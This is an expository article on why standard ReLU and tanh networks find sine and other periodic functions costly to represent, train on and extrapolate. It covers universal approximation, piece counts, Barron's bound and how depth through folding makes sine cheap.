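# Why standard neural networks struggle with periodic functions such as sine, and what spectral bias explains

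## What a ReLU network computes and what a sine wave demands of it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which are set by training so that the function's outputs come close to a collection of examples. Such networks recognise images and play Go, but the ordinary sort is known to struggle with periodic functions. These functions repeat at regular intervals, and the sine is the simplest of them. The weakness matters in practice because many measured quantities run in cycles. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, mention the weather over a day and a year, the body's internal clock and the number of passengers on the metro.

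A standard network can approximate a sine wave to any accuracy over a bounded range of inputs, but it may need many units to do so. It usually learns high-frequency waves much more slowly than low-frequency ones, and it fails to continue the wave outside the range of its training data. Researchers often attribute these difficulties to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the quickly varying parts. However, spectral bias is a property of training, and some of these difficulties would remain even if training worked perfectly.

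### Units, layers and straight pieces

A neural network is built from units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each input by a constant (a weight), adds the products and another constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total. With a single input x, a unit computes σ(wx + b), where w is the weight, b the bias and σ the activation function. Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and the layers between the network's input and output are the hidden layers. The network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of the units in the last hidden layer, plus a constant.

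Width is the number of units in a hidden layer. Depth is the number of hidden layers, as in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025). *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) also counts the output layer, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2 under its convention.

The two activation functions that matter most here are the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). ReLU outputs max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Tanh maps any total to a value between −1 and 1. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that tanh is close to a straight line near zero and that its slope approaches zero in both directions. The activation function has to bend, because if it were a straight line, any number of layers would still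 produce a straight line.

*Shallow Neural Network* (Münchmeyer, 2024), a lecture that reproduces pages of Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, works through a ReLU network with one input, three hidden units, one output and ten parameters. Each hidden unit computes a line, and ReLU sets the line to zero wherever it is negative. The output adds up the three clipped lines with their weights. It has a kink where a unit's line crosses zero, because the unit switches on or off there. Between neighbouring kinks the set of active units does not change, so the output is a straight line. Its slope is the sum of input weight times output weight over the active units. Three units therefore give at most three kinks and four straight pieces.

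With the right constants, three units make a triangular bump. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, give the general formula; for a bump that starts at 0, peaks at ½ and ends at 1, it reads

H(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) + 2·max(0, x − 1).

The table follows the sum at a few inputs.

| x | 2·max(0, x) | −4·max(0, x − ½) | 2·max(0, x − 1) | H(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
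| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −6 | 2 | 0 |

The first unit makes the output rise with slope 2. At ½, a second unit with slope −4 turns on, and the output starts to fall. At 1, the last unit cancels the remaining slope of −2, so the output stays at zero after that. The last unit outputs zero between 0 and 1, so two units are enough on that interval.

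With one input and one hidden layer of W units, a ReLU network's output has at most W kinks, whatever the weights. According to *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues, 2019), W units can reproduce any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 that consists of straight pieces with W − 1 kinks inside the interval. The remaining unit supplies the slope of the first piece. Adding layers can produce far more kinks than there are units, but it cannot produce a curve. DeVore and colleagues prove that the output of every ReLU network, deep or shallow, is continuous and has finitely many straight pieces.

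A sine wave has no straight stretch, so a ReLU network can only approximate it, even on a short interval. Tanh networks have smooth outputs, but their units work similarly, each contributing one gradual step. The difference of two shifted steps, tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1), is a rounded bump.

### Waves, frequency and Fourier series

A function f is periodic if some fixed distance p satisfies f(x + p) = f(x) for every x, and the smallest such p is the period. For sin(x) the period is 2π, about 6.28. Frequency will mean the number of complete waves over the range of inputs used for training. On the interval from 0 to 2π, sin(x) has frequency 1 and sin(10x) has frequency 10; sin(x) on the interval from 0 to 20π has frequency 10 as well. For the question of what a network can represent, those last two cases are the same problem. If a network outputs S(x), then changing only the weights and biases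 of its first layer gives S(ax + c), as DeVore and colleagues note, so stretching the axis costs no extra units. The number of waves is what counts. (Training is more sensitive to the scale of the inputs.)

Each wave changes direction twice, once at the crest and once at the trough, and a straight piece cannot change direction. To follow k waves up and down, a ReLU network therefore needs at least 2k kinks. One wave of sin(x), from 0 to 2π, needs kinks at π/2 and 3π/2, and a hidden layer of three units can provide them:

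Z(x) = (2/π)·[max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − π/2) + 2·max(0, x − 3π/2)].

This zigzag climbs from 0 to 1, falls to −1 and returns to 0. It matches the sine at every crest, trough and zero crossing, and is off by at most about 0.21 in between. Each additional wave needs two more units, so ten waves need 21 units at this rather crude accuracy.

Sine waves are also a standard way to describe other functions. In the early nineteenth century, while studying heat flow, Joseph Fourier proposed that more or less any function on an interval could be written as a sum of sines and cosines of increasing frequency. On an interval of length 2π, this sum, now called a Fourier series, has the form a₀ + a₁cos(x) + b₁sin(x) + a₂cos(2x) + b₂sin(2x) + …. For well-behaved functions, it converges to the function itself. Each coefficient measures how much of one frequency the function contains and is computed from the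 integral of the function times the matching sine or cosine. The zigzag above, for instance, equals (8/π²)·[sin(x) − sin(3x)/9 + sin(5x)/25 − …]. Most of it is a sine of frequency 1 with height 0.81, and its corners come from small amounts of frequency 3, 5 and so on. The difference between a network's output and its target can be split in the same way to measure how much of the remaining error lies at low frequencies and how much at high ones.

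### Training by gradient descent

A person who knew the answer chose the zigzag's weights. In practice, a network starts with random constants, and an algorithm adjusts them using a set of training points. Each training point pairs an input xᵢ with its target value, here yᵢ = sin(xᵢ), for i = 1, …, n. The training range is the interval the inputs come from. Predicting at new inputs between the training points is interpolation, and predicting outside the training range is extrapolation.

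The usual measure of error for a task like this is the mean squared error E, the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the training points, where f is the network's current output. For each weight and bias θ, gradient descent computes how E would change if only θ grew slightly. It then moves each θ a small distance in the direction that reduces E, replacing it with θ − η·(∂E/∂θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this update thousands of times.

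The training error depends only on the network's outputs at the training points, so it does not directly reward continuing a sine wave past the last of them. Gradient descent is also a local search that follows the slope of the error from the current weights. Petersen and Zech explain that this error is typically not a convex function of the weights, meaning that it is not shaped like a simple bowl with a single bottom, so in general gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best available weights. Individual units can also stop learning. If a ReLU unit's total is negative at every training point, its output there is zero, and so is the slope of the error with respect to its weights. Gradient descent then leaves that unit unchanged, and the network has one fewer kink for fitting the wave.

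### Four questions about sin(x)

The claim that neural networks are bad at sine can mean several things. An example target is sin(x) on a bounded interval, such as 0 to 20π, which contains ten full waves.

By the universal approximation theorem, both ReLU and tanh networks can come within any given error of the sine on that interval. This is plausible for ReLU because a zigzag with more and shorter pieces can follow the curve more closely. The theorem guarantees only that such a network exists. The size needed with one hidden layer of ReLU units depends on the number of waves and the error allowed.

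Even when suitable weights exist, training from a random start may not find them. A network that fits the sine well on an interval can also fail outside it. The three-unit zigzag Z is a decent copy of the sine between 0 and 2π, but after its last kink it is a single rising line. It reaches 2 at x = 3π and 16 at x = 10π, while the sine is 0 at both points. A better fit inside the interval does not remove the problem, because every ReLU network approaches a straight line far enough out and every tanh network approaches a constant, as Ziyin and colleagues prove.

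Petersen and Zech divide the theory of deep learning similarly, into approximation (which covers both existence and size), optimisation and generalisation. Their last heading differs from the one here because generalisation concerns new points from the same source as the training data, which for a sine wave on a fixed interval means interpolation. Extrapolation is harder because the new points come from a region with no training data.

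In a NASA experiment reported in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025), Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 512 units, about a million weights and biases, on a sine that makes 24 waves between 0 and 1. The only input was the number x. The training data had about 7,000 points between 0 and 0.7, a range that holds almost 17 waves, or about 400 points per wave. The error score was the average absolute error divided by the sine's average distance from its mean, so a perfect fit scores 0 and a network that outputs the mean everywhere scores 1.

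With suitable weights, a network of this size can certainly do better than 1. The stretch from 0 to 0.7 contains 34 crests and troughs, so a zigzag through all of them takes 35 ReLU units, a small fraction of one 512-unit layer, and would score about 0.21. The experiment used exponential linear units instead, which equal ReLU for positive totals and level off smoothly at −1 for negative ones. With large enough weights, they bend almost as sharply as ReLU does. They also leave positive numbers unchanged, so the other four layers could pass the zigzag on.

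Training did not find them. Across five random starts, each trained for 1,500 passes through the data, the median and best scores on the training range itself were both 1.003, no better than a flat line. The network failed in the same way at 17 waves and at about 22.6.

The result comes from one training recipe, which minimised absolute error instead of squared error and penalised large weights. That penalty discourages sharp bends. Still, problems with the data or with the recipe in general can't fully explain the result. When Powell and colleagues gave the same network sines and cosines of x at a range of frequencies instead of x itself, and kept the rest of the training the same, the score on the training range fell to 0.001.

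## Universal approximation and the cost of sine with one hidden layer

The universal approximation theorem is a family of results from around 1990. In the version that Petersen and Zech prove, the activation function σ may have a finite number of jumps but must stay bounded on every bounded interval. Choose any continuous function f, any closed and bounded region K of inputs, and any error ε greater than zero. If σ is not a polynomial, then some number of units N and some weights and biases give

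|f(x) − [c₁·σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + c_N·σ(w_N x + b_N)]| < ε for every x in K.

If σ is a polynomial, then for some continuous functions no N works. The inequality bounds the largest error anywhere in the region, which is stricter than requiring a small average error at the training points.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the result for continuous sigmoidal units, whose output tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved it for every unit that rises from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing, even one that jumps. Tanh rises from −1 to 1, so halving it and adding ½ gives such a unit. ReLU grows without limit, but max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) is a ramp from 0 to 1, so two ReLU units can replace one such unit. Hornik (1991) showed that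 the unit doesn't have to rise in this way, as long as it is bounded and not constant. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that only polynomial units fail.

A network with one hidden layer of cubic units cannot approximate three periods of a sine with an error below 1 everywhere, however many units it has. Its output is a polynomial of degree at most three, so it changes sign at most three times. Three periods of a sine have three crests at 1 alternating with three troughs at −1, so an output that close to the sine would have to change sign five times.

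For a smooth σ that is not a polynomial, the proof takes two units whose input weights differ by a small amount h, subtracts one from the other and divides by h, which gives approximately x·σ′(wx + b). Repeating this k times and setting w to zero gives xᵏ times a constant, which is nonzero for some choice of b. Combinations of units can therefore approximate every power of x, and so every polynomial. Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval.

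Biases also matter. Leshno and colleagues show this with units that compute sin(wx) without a bias. Each unit's output changes sign when x does, and so does any sum of these outputs. No such sum can approximate cos(x) between −1 and 1, because cosine has the same value at x and −x. Adding a bias of π/2 solves this, since sin(x + π/2) = cos(x).

### What the theorem leaves open

Sine meets the first condition, continuity, but a square wave that jumps between −1 and 1 does not. The output of a ReLU or tanh network is continuous, so its worst-case error near each jump is at least 1. Hornik and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such functions, that a network can be accurate everywhere except on an arbitrarily small set of inputs.

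The second condition is that the bounded region must be chosen before the network. For sin(x) on the interval from 0 to 20π, the theorem guarantees that some network approximates those ten waves, but the guarantee does not extend beyond 20π.

The theorem puts no limit on the number of units N, which may depend on the target, the region and the error. Hornik and colleagues state that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", but he was thinking of functions of many inputs. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, describe the classical theorems as qualitative because they give no rate at which the error falls.

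We can know that an activation function is universal and still know little about how many units a network needs, as an extreme example shows. Petersen and Zech construct a continuous activation function with which a single unit can approximate every continuous function on every bounded interval. They list all polynomials with rational coefficients, which is possible because there are countably many, and lay them end to end along the axis. Any continuous function on a bounded interval is close to one of these polynomials, so the unit's weight and bias only need to select the right stretch. Such a unit would be hopeless to train, but its activation function satisfies the theorem just as ReLU does.

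The theorem does not limit the size of the weights either. The proof by subtraction repeatedly divides by h, which produces enormous output weights. The powers of x are also awkward to use, because in a Taylor series for ten waves of a sine, centered on the middle of the interval, individual terms reach about three trillion and have to cancel almost perfectly to leave a number between −1 and 1.

The theorem does not cover training. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning". Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a definite relation between input and target. Only the first two are possible for a noise-free sine on a bounded interval, and the second can be checked by counting hidden units.

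### A proof for the sine

With one input and ReLU units, the proof is short. Take m waves of sin(x), on the interval from 0 to 2πm, and divide the interval into P equal stretches of length h, with end points x₀ = 0, x₁, …, x_P. Mark the points of the sine curve at these positions and join neighbours by straight lines. If sⱼ is the slope of the line that starts at xⱼ, then the network

S(x) = s₀·max(0, x) + (s₁ − s₀)·max(0, x − x₁) + … + (s_{P−1} − s_{P−2})·max(0, x − x_{P−1})

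traces exactly this broken line, because each unit adds the change in slope at its own kink. It has P units.

Between two neighbouring points, the gap between the sine and the line is zero at both ends, and its second derivative is that of the sine, which never exceeds 1 in size. The gap is therefore at most as large as the parabola that has second derivative −1 and is zero at the same two ends. That parabola has height h²/8, so the error is below ε whenever h < √(8ε), which holds for large enough P.

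The construction works for any other continuous function of one input, provided the points are close enough together that the function varies by less than ε between neighbours. With tanh units, steep steps can replace the kinks and form a staircase that follows the curve, though this uses more units than necessary.

For an error of 0.01, the broken line uses 23 units per wave. Placing its segments better lowers this number, but only up to a point.

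### Counting straight pieces

A network that outputs zero everywhere has a maximum error of 1 on a sine wave. To keep the error below 1 everywhere, the output must be positive at each crest and negative at each trough. Since m waves have 2m alternating crests and troughs, the output must change sign at least 2m − 1 times. The output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and each can cross zero only once, so it needs at least 2m − 1 pieces. With one hidden layer, this takes at least 2m − 2 units, however well the network is trained.

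This bound is low enough to allow a single straight piece for one wave, and the falling line 0.22·(π − x) does stay within 0.7 of the sine from 0 to 2π. The zigzag from the previous section, which follows every turn of the sine, needs 2m + 1 units, only three more than the minimum.

Accuracy costs much more. On a short stretch of length h, the line that joins two points of a curve f lies entirely on one side of the curve. It misses by about h²|f″|/8 in the middle, where f″ is the second derivative, a measure of how sharply the curve bends. Moving the line half that distance towards the curve balances the error, so that it is h²|f″|/16 in one direction at the middle and the same amount in the other direction at the ends. No straight line does better. An allowed error of ε therefore permits a piece of length

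h = 4·√(ε/|f″|),

which is short where the curve bends sharply and long where it is nearly straight. A small stretch dx uses up dx/h of a piece, and adding these fractions along the interval gives the number of pieces:

P ≈ (1/(4√ε)) · ∫ √|f″(x)| dx.

*On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation* (Sasao, Frenzen and Butler, 2010) studies this count for high-speed circuits that compute a function from straight segments. Petersen and Zech include a proof, as a guided exercise, that as ε shrinks, no function made of straight pieces can achieve the approximation with fewer pieces. Their version allows disconnected pieces, so it also covers the connected pieces of a ReLU network.

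For the sine, |f″(x)| is |sin(x)|, and the integral of √|sin(x)| over one wave is about 4.79. Dividing by 4 gives

P ≈ 1.2/√ε pieces per wave.

An error of 0.01 takes about 12 pieces per wave, and an error of 0.0001 about 120. Pieces of equal length would be simpler, but every piece would have to be short enough to fit the crests, which raises the number of pieces per wave from 1.2/√ε to 1.6/√ε for an error of ε.

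The formula is exact only in the limit of small errors. For larger errors, it overestimates the number of pieces by roughly one per wave, because a single piece can run through a zero crossing, where the sine is almost straight. For example, a zigzag whose peaks reach 1.14 instead of 1 has an error of about 0.14 with two pieces per wave, while the formula gives 3.2.

The table applies these counts to 100 waves, for instance sin(100x) on the interval from 0 to 2π.

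| Largest error anywhere | Pieces per wave | ReLU units in one hidden layer, for 100 waves |
|---|---|---|
| just under 1 | about 2 | at least 198 |
| 0.14 | 2 | 201 |
| 0.01 | about 12 | about 1,200 |
| 0.0001 | about 120 | about 12,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,200 | about 120,000 |

The smallest error that a hidden layer of W ReLU units can reach on m waves is about 1.44·(m/W)². If the frequency doubles and the width stays the same, this error becomes four times as large. Doubling the width as well brings it back to its original value. The number of units needed for a given error is therefore proportional to the frequency, and each additional correct decimal place multiplies that number by about 3.2.

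### Smooth units

The second limitation arises because ReLU's pieces are straight. Petersen and Zech prove that for any target with three continuous derivatives that is not a straight line, the error of a function with P straight pieces shrinks no faster than 1/P². Extra smoothness in the target helps a network of smooth units, but not a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

Hornik and colleagues used a smooth unit in their proof, the "cosine squasher" of Gallant and White. It outputs 0 up to −π/2, (1 + sin z)/2 between −π/2 and π/2, and 1 after that, so its rising part is half a sine wave. Placing 2m + 1 of these units side by side, alternately rising and falling, reproduces m waves exactly.

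Tanh contains no piece of a sine, but it comes surprisingly close. Consider a row of tanh steps with their centres π apart and alternating signs:

S(x) = 2.887·[tanh((x + 2π)/2) − tanh((x + π)/2) + tanh(x/2) − tanh((x − π)/2) + … + tanh((x − 2πm − 2π)/2)].

The row uses 2m + 5 units to fit m waves, with two for each wave and five more to cover the ends. Its output stays within about 0.002 of sin(x) between 0 and 2πm. For example, the seven-unit version for a single wave gives 0.998 at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1. A ReLU network needs about 27 units per wave for the same accuracy.

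The Fourier series explains this. An endless row of such steps repeats every 2π, so it is a sum of sines with frequencies 1, 3, 5 and so on. Steep steps would form a square wave with large high-frequency parts. These steps are gentle enough to overlap with their neighbours, and the overlap cancels nearly everything except the lowest frequency. The sine at three times that frequency has only 0.19 per cent of the main sine's amplitude. This ratio shrinks exponentially as the steps become gentler, and replacing x/2 with x/4 reduces it to 3.5 millionths. More of the main wave cancels too, so the output weights have to grow from about 3 to about 33. The row also needs ten extra units at each end instead of two. For 100 waves, this version uses 221 tanh units and has an error of about five millionths. A ReLU layer would need more than 50,000 units to be as accurate.

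More waves still require more tanh units. Suppose all W units have the same input weight w, and therefore equally steep steps, as they do in this row. If y = e^(2wx), each unit has the form (ky − 1)/(ky + 1) with k positive. The sum of all the units and the constant is then a polynomial in y of degree at most W, divided by something positive, so it changes sign at most W times. Approximating m waves with an error below 1 therefore takes at least 2m − 1 of these units. The number of units needed grows with frequency much as it does for ReLU, but greater accuracy comes mostly from larger weights.

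The cancellation between overlapping steps is delicate, and nothing in the argument suggests that gradient descent would arrive at it from a random start.

### Many inputs and Barron's bound

Covering a region with small flat pieces quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs and ten subdivisions of each, the region splits into ten billion cells. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) identifies a large class of functions for which one hidden layer avoids this rapid growth.

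Barron described each function by how strongly it oscillates. The measure, C_f, adds up the waves in the function's Fourier representation, each counted as its height times its rate of oscillation. For sin(ωx), C_f is ω. For a sum of sines, it is at most the sum of the heights times the ω's. On a ball of radius r, some network with one hidden layer of n sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most

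(2r·C_f)²/n.

The exponent of n does not depend on the number of inputs, but C_f can depend on it. Barron warns that C_f is often exponentially large when there are many inputs.

For a sine of one input that makes m waves between −r and r, 2r·C_f equals 2πm, and the bound becomes (2πm)²/n. To keep the bound below a fixed error, n has to grow with the square of the frequency. The square comes from the proof. A sine can be written as a weighted mixture of infinitely many small steps, up where the wave rises and down where it falls, with a total weight proportional to the number of waves. Barron in effect draws n steps at random from this mixture and averages them. The expected squared error of the average is at most the square of the total weight divided by n, and at least one draw must have an error no larger than the expected one.

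Drawing units at random is a poor way to build a sine, so Barron's bound is loose. For a sine with ten waves, a constant output of 0 has a mean squared error of 0.5, and the bound drops below that only with more than about 7,900 units. Yet 21 ramp-shaped units, one for each straight piece, are enough to make a ten-wave zigzag with a mean squared error of 0.023. The bound guarantees that error only with about 173,000 units.

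An upper bound of this kind shows that a certain number of units is enough, but not that the target needs that many, so it is no evidence that the number of units required grows with the square of a sine's frequency. With one input, the number required grows in proportion to the frequency, as the count of pieces and the row of tanh steps both show. Barron points out that the bound is not the best possible for functions of few inputs. With a single input, n step-shaped units can achieve a squared error of (r·C_f/n)², which for m waves means an error of πm/n.

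Approximating a single sine wave does not take more hidden units when there are more inputs. The function sin(k₁x₁ + … + k_d x_d) varies in only one direction, and every hidden unit can have input weights that point in that direction, so the problem is the same as with one input. Barron's theorem is useful for functions that combine waves in many directions.

Some methods choose n functions in advance and adjust only how much of each to add. Examples are a polynomial or Fourier series with a fixed list of terms, and a network whose hidden layer is frozen so that only the output weights are trained. Barron proves that for such methods, the worst-case error over that class of functions shrinks no faster than in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the error can take about a thousand times as many functions, whereas Barron's error bound for an adjustable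 hidden layer halves with four times as many units.

The hard cases in the proof are exponentially many waves with similar frequencies and different directions. Given n fixed functions and any 2n mutually orthogonal waves, meaning that none helps to approximate another, even the best combination of the functions misses at least half the mean square of at least one wave. Adjustable units avoid this problem because their directions can be set to match whichever waves are present. Barron also cites a proof that for functions of several inputs no sigmoidal network can achieve a worst-case squared error of smaller order than (1/n)^(1 + 2/d), so with many inputs the 1/n rate is nearly the best possible.

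Barron adapts a lemma by Jones to show that one can add units one at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining error, and still meet the bound. But choosing each unit requires a search over all possible directions, and Barron knew of no algorithm proven to finish this search in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

### Possible and cheap

The universal approximation theorem applies to both sin(x) and sin(1000x) on the interval from 0 to 2π, although a ReLU layer needs roughly a thousand times as many units for the second. The theorem also holds for ReLU, tanh and sine activations, although the number of units they need can differ widely. To match 100 waves to within 0.002, one hidden layer needs about 2,700 ReLU units, 205 tanh units, or a single sine unit.

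Even the largest of these networks is small by modern standards, so the number of units needed to represent sine cannot by itself explain failures like the one Powell and colleagues observed. If their first hidden layer had used ReLU units, it could have fitted each wave with about 30 linear pieces, enough for an error below 0.002.

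## How depth makes sine cheap to represent

The counts in the previous section apply to networks with one hidden layer, where each ReLU unit adds at most one kink. Units in a second hidden layer receive functions that already rise and fall, so each unit can add a kink on every rise and every fall. A repeating function therefore needs far fewer units in a deep network. A network with eleven hidden layers and 43 ReLU units in total can approximate 1,024 waves of a cosine to within 0.01, while a network with one hidden layer needs about 12,000 units.

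### Folding the input

The construction starts from the triangular bump in the first section, which mathematicians call the hat function. Between 0 and 1, it is

g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

The hat function g equals 2x for x from 0 to ½ and 2 − 2x from ½ to 1. Suppose a second copy of g takes the output of the first as its input. As x rises from 0 to ½, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete hat. As x rises from ½ to 1, g(x) falls from 1 to 0, so the second copy traces the hat again in reverse. The result is two hats side by side, each half as wide as the original.

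Applying the hat function s times in a row gives a sawtooth, g_s, with 2^(s−1) teeth and 2^s straight pieces, because each further application folds the input again and doubles the number of teeth. Each application takes one hidden layer of two units, so ten layers, or 20 units, give 1,024 straight pieces. A single hidden layer needs 1,024 units to produce that many.

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used this sawtooth to prove that a deep network can need exponentially fewer units than a shallow one. The task is to classify 2^k evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network with two units in each of 2k layers classifies every point correctly, but a network with few layers gets at least a sixth of them wrong unless its width grows exponentially with k. Adding a fixed number of units to a single-layer network corrects a fixed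 number of points, while adding them to a deep network can correct a fixed fraction of the points.

The sawtooth already roughly approximates a cosine wave. The function 1 − 2g_s(x) stays within 0.21 of cos(π·2^s·x), the same accuracy as the zigzag through the crests and troughs. The training data that Powell and colleagues' million-weight network failed to fit covered almost 17 periods. Six layers of two units would be enough to approximate them to within 0.21.

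Better accuracy comes from an exact identity, which Perekrestenko, Elbrächter and colleagues (2018), in *The Universal Approximation Power of Finite-Width Deep ReLU Networks*, used to approximate cosines. For every x between 0 and 1,

cos(2π·2^s·x) = cos(2π·g_s(x)).

The identity is trivial for s = 0. If it holds for s folds, then replacing x with g(x) turns the right side into cos(2π·g_{s+1}(x)) and the left side into cos(2π·2^s·g(x)). For x up to ½, the left side is cos(2π·2^(s+1)·x). For larger x it is cos(2π·2^(s+1) − 2π·2^(s+1)·x), which has the same value because cosine is even and has period 2π. So the identity also holds for s + 1 folds.

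Placing s folding layers before a network that approximates one wave, cos(2πy) for y between 0 and 1, therefore produces 2^s waves. Ten folds give 1,024 waves. The folding is exact and its output lies between 0 and 1, so the largest error over all the waves equals the largest error over one. Shifting the input by a quarter of a wave turns the cosine into a sine.

The simplest way to make the one wave is the broken line from the previous section, which uses 23 units for an error of 0.01. The table compares the resulting deep network with a one-hidden-layer network of the same accuracy.

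| Waves | Folding layers | Units in the deep network | Units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 31 | about 190 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 43 | about 12,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 63 | about 12.5 million |

### A smooth wave from straight pieces

The last layer of this network still produces an ordinary broken line, so each additional correct decimal place multiplies the number of units it needs by about 3.2. Depth can reduce that number too, as Yarotsky (2016) showed in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, starting with a fast way to compute x².

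Between 0 and 1, the straight line x is a poor approximation of x². It is too high by x − x², which peaks at ¼ in the middle. Subtracting a hat of height ¼ gives the broken line that meets x² at 0, ½ and 1. What remains on each half is a copy of the original gap, half as wide and a quarter as high, so the next correction is a sawtooth with two teeth of height 1/16. After m corrections the approximation is

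f_m(x) = x − g_1(x)/4 − g_2(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m,

and its largest error is 2^(−2m−2). The table follows the calculation for x = 0.3, where the exact answer is 0.09.

| Corrections | Amount subtracted | Result at x = 0.3 | Largest error for any x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6/4 | 0.15 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8/16 | 0.1 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4/64 | 0.09375 | 0.0039 |
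| 4 | 0.8/256 | 0.090625 | 0.00098 |

Each layer produces the next sawtooth from the previous one, so each correction needs only one more layer. In a version with three units per layer, two units compute the fold and one carries the running total. Ten such layers, with 30 units in total, reduce the error to about a quarter of a millionth. A single hidden layer needs more than 700 units to reach the same error.

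Squares can be combined into products, because xy = ½·[(x + y)² − x² − y²]. Multiplying by x repeatedly gives all its powers, and weighted sums of those powers give polynomials. Perekrestenko and colleagues build the polynomial one power at a time. Each stage passes on x, the sum so far and the latest power, so the network's width doesn't depend on the polynomial's degree.

The last step is the Taylor series

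cos(2πy) = 1 − (2πy)²/2! + (2πy)⁴/4! − (2πy)⁶/6! + …

Stopping the Taylor series at the twentieth power leaves an error of at most 0.0011 for y between 0 and 1. No term exceeds 86, because the series only has to describe one wave and the folding layers produce the repetition. In a Taylor series that covers ten waves at once, individual terms reach about three trillion, as the previous section noted.

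### The theorem for cosine

Combining the two constructions gives the theorem that Perekrestenko and colleagues proved. For every a > 0, every D ≥ 1 and every sufficiently small error ε, some ReLU network of width 21 stays within ε of cos(ax) for all x between −D and D. Its depth is at most

C₁·(log 1/ε)² + C₂·log(aD),

rounding aD up to a whole number, and its weights stay below a fixed constant. Neither that constant nor C₁ and C₂ depend on a, D or ε.

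The second term is the depth needed for frequency. On the interval from −D to D, cos(ax) completes aD/π waves, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of waves. The first term is the depth needed for accuracy. It contains a square because the degree of the polynomial and the number of layers in each multiplication both grow in proportion to the number of correct decimal places.

*Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by the same group, reduces the width to 9 and keeps every weight between −1 and 1. It computes each product as ¼·[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], which takes two squarings instead of three. The polynomial now has to fit only half a wave, because cos(π·2^s·x) also equals cos(π·g_s(x)).

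The theorem does not give values for C₁ and C₂. For moderate accuracy, the 23-unit broken line is smaller than any chain of multiplications. The polynomial is smaller only when the error must be very small.

The savings in frequency also depend on the waves being identical. Suppose instead that each of N bumps can point up or down independently, and that one architecture must produce every such pattern by changing its weights. Yarotsky uses the known result that a ReLU architecture with W weights can produce every pattern of two labels on at most a constant times W² points. The number of weights must therefore grow at least in proportion to √N, however deep the network, while a number proportional to log N is enough for N identical waves.

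### How many layers a sine requires

Folding is close to the best that a ReLU network can do. The proof needs only two rules for counting straight pieces, both given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). If two functions have s and t straight pieces, their sum has at most s + t, and feeding one into the other gives at most s·t.

Telgarsky applied these rules layer by layer. In a network with w units per layer, each unit adds up w functions, which multiplies the number of pieces by at most w. Applying ReLU then at most doubles that number, because each straight piece can cross zero only once. After L hidden layers, the output has at most (2w)^L pieces.

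A network needs at least 1,999,999 pieces to approximate a million waves with an error below 1 everywhere. With ten units per layer, four hidden layers give at most 160,000 pieces, so the network needs at least five. Counting kinks gives a tighter limit. Each of a layer's w units can add at most one kink to each existing piece, so the layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most w + 1. Six layers of ten units therefore give at most 1,771,561 pieces, so the network needs at least seven.

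Seven layers of ten units each, or 70 units in total, can represent a million sine waves with the accuracy of a zigzag. Each layer can fold the interval into ten pieces instead of two, so seven layers produce ten million pieces.

The same count limits accuracy when the depth is fixed. For any twice continuously differentiable function that is not a straight line, Yarotsky proved that a ReLU network with L hidden layers needs at least

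c·ε^(−1/(2L))

units for an error of ε, where c depends on the function and on L. The network has a limited number of pieces, so at least one of them must cover a fairly long stretch on which the target bends, and a straight line over a stretch of length h misses the curve by an amount proportional to h². With one hidden layer, the bound is the familiar 1/√ε.

The limit also applies to root-mean-square error, not only to the error at a network's worst point. Yang (2024), in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*, states that root-mean-square error can shrink no faster than W^(−2L) as the width W grows.

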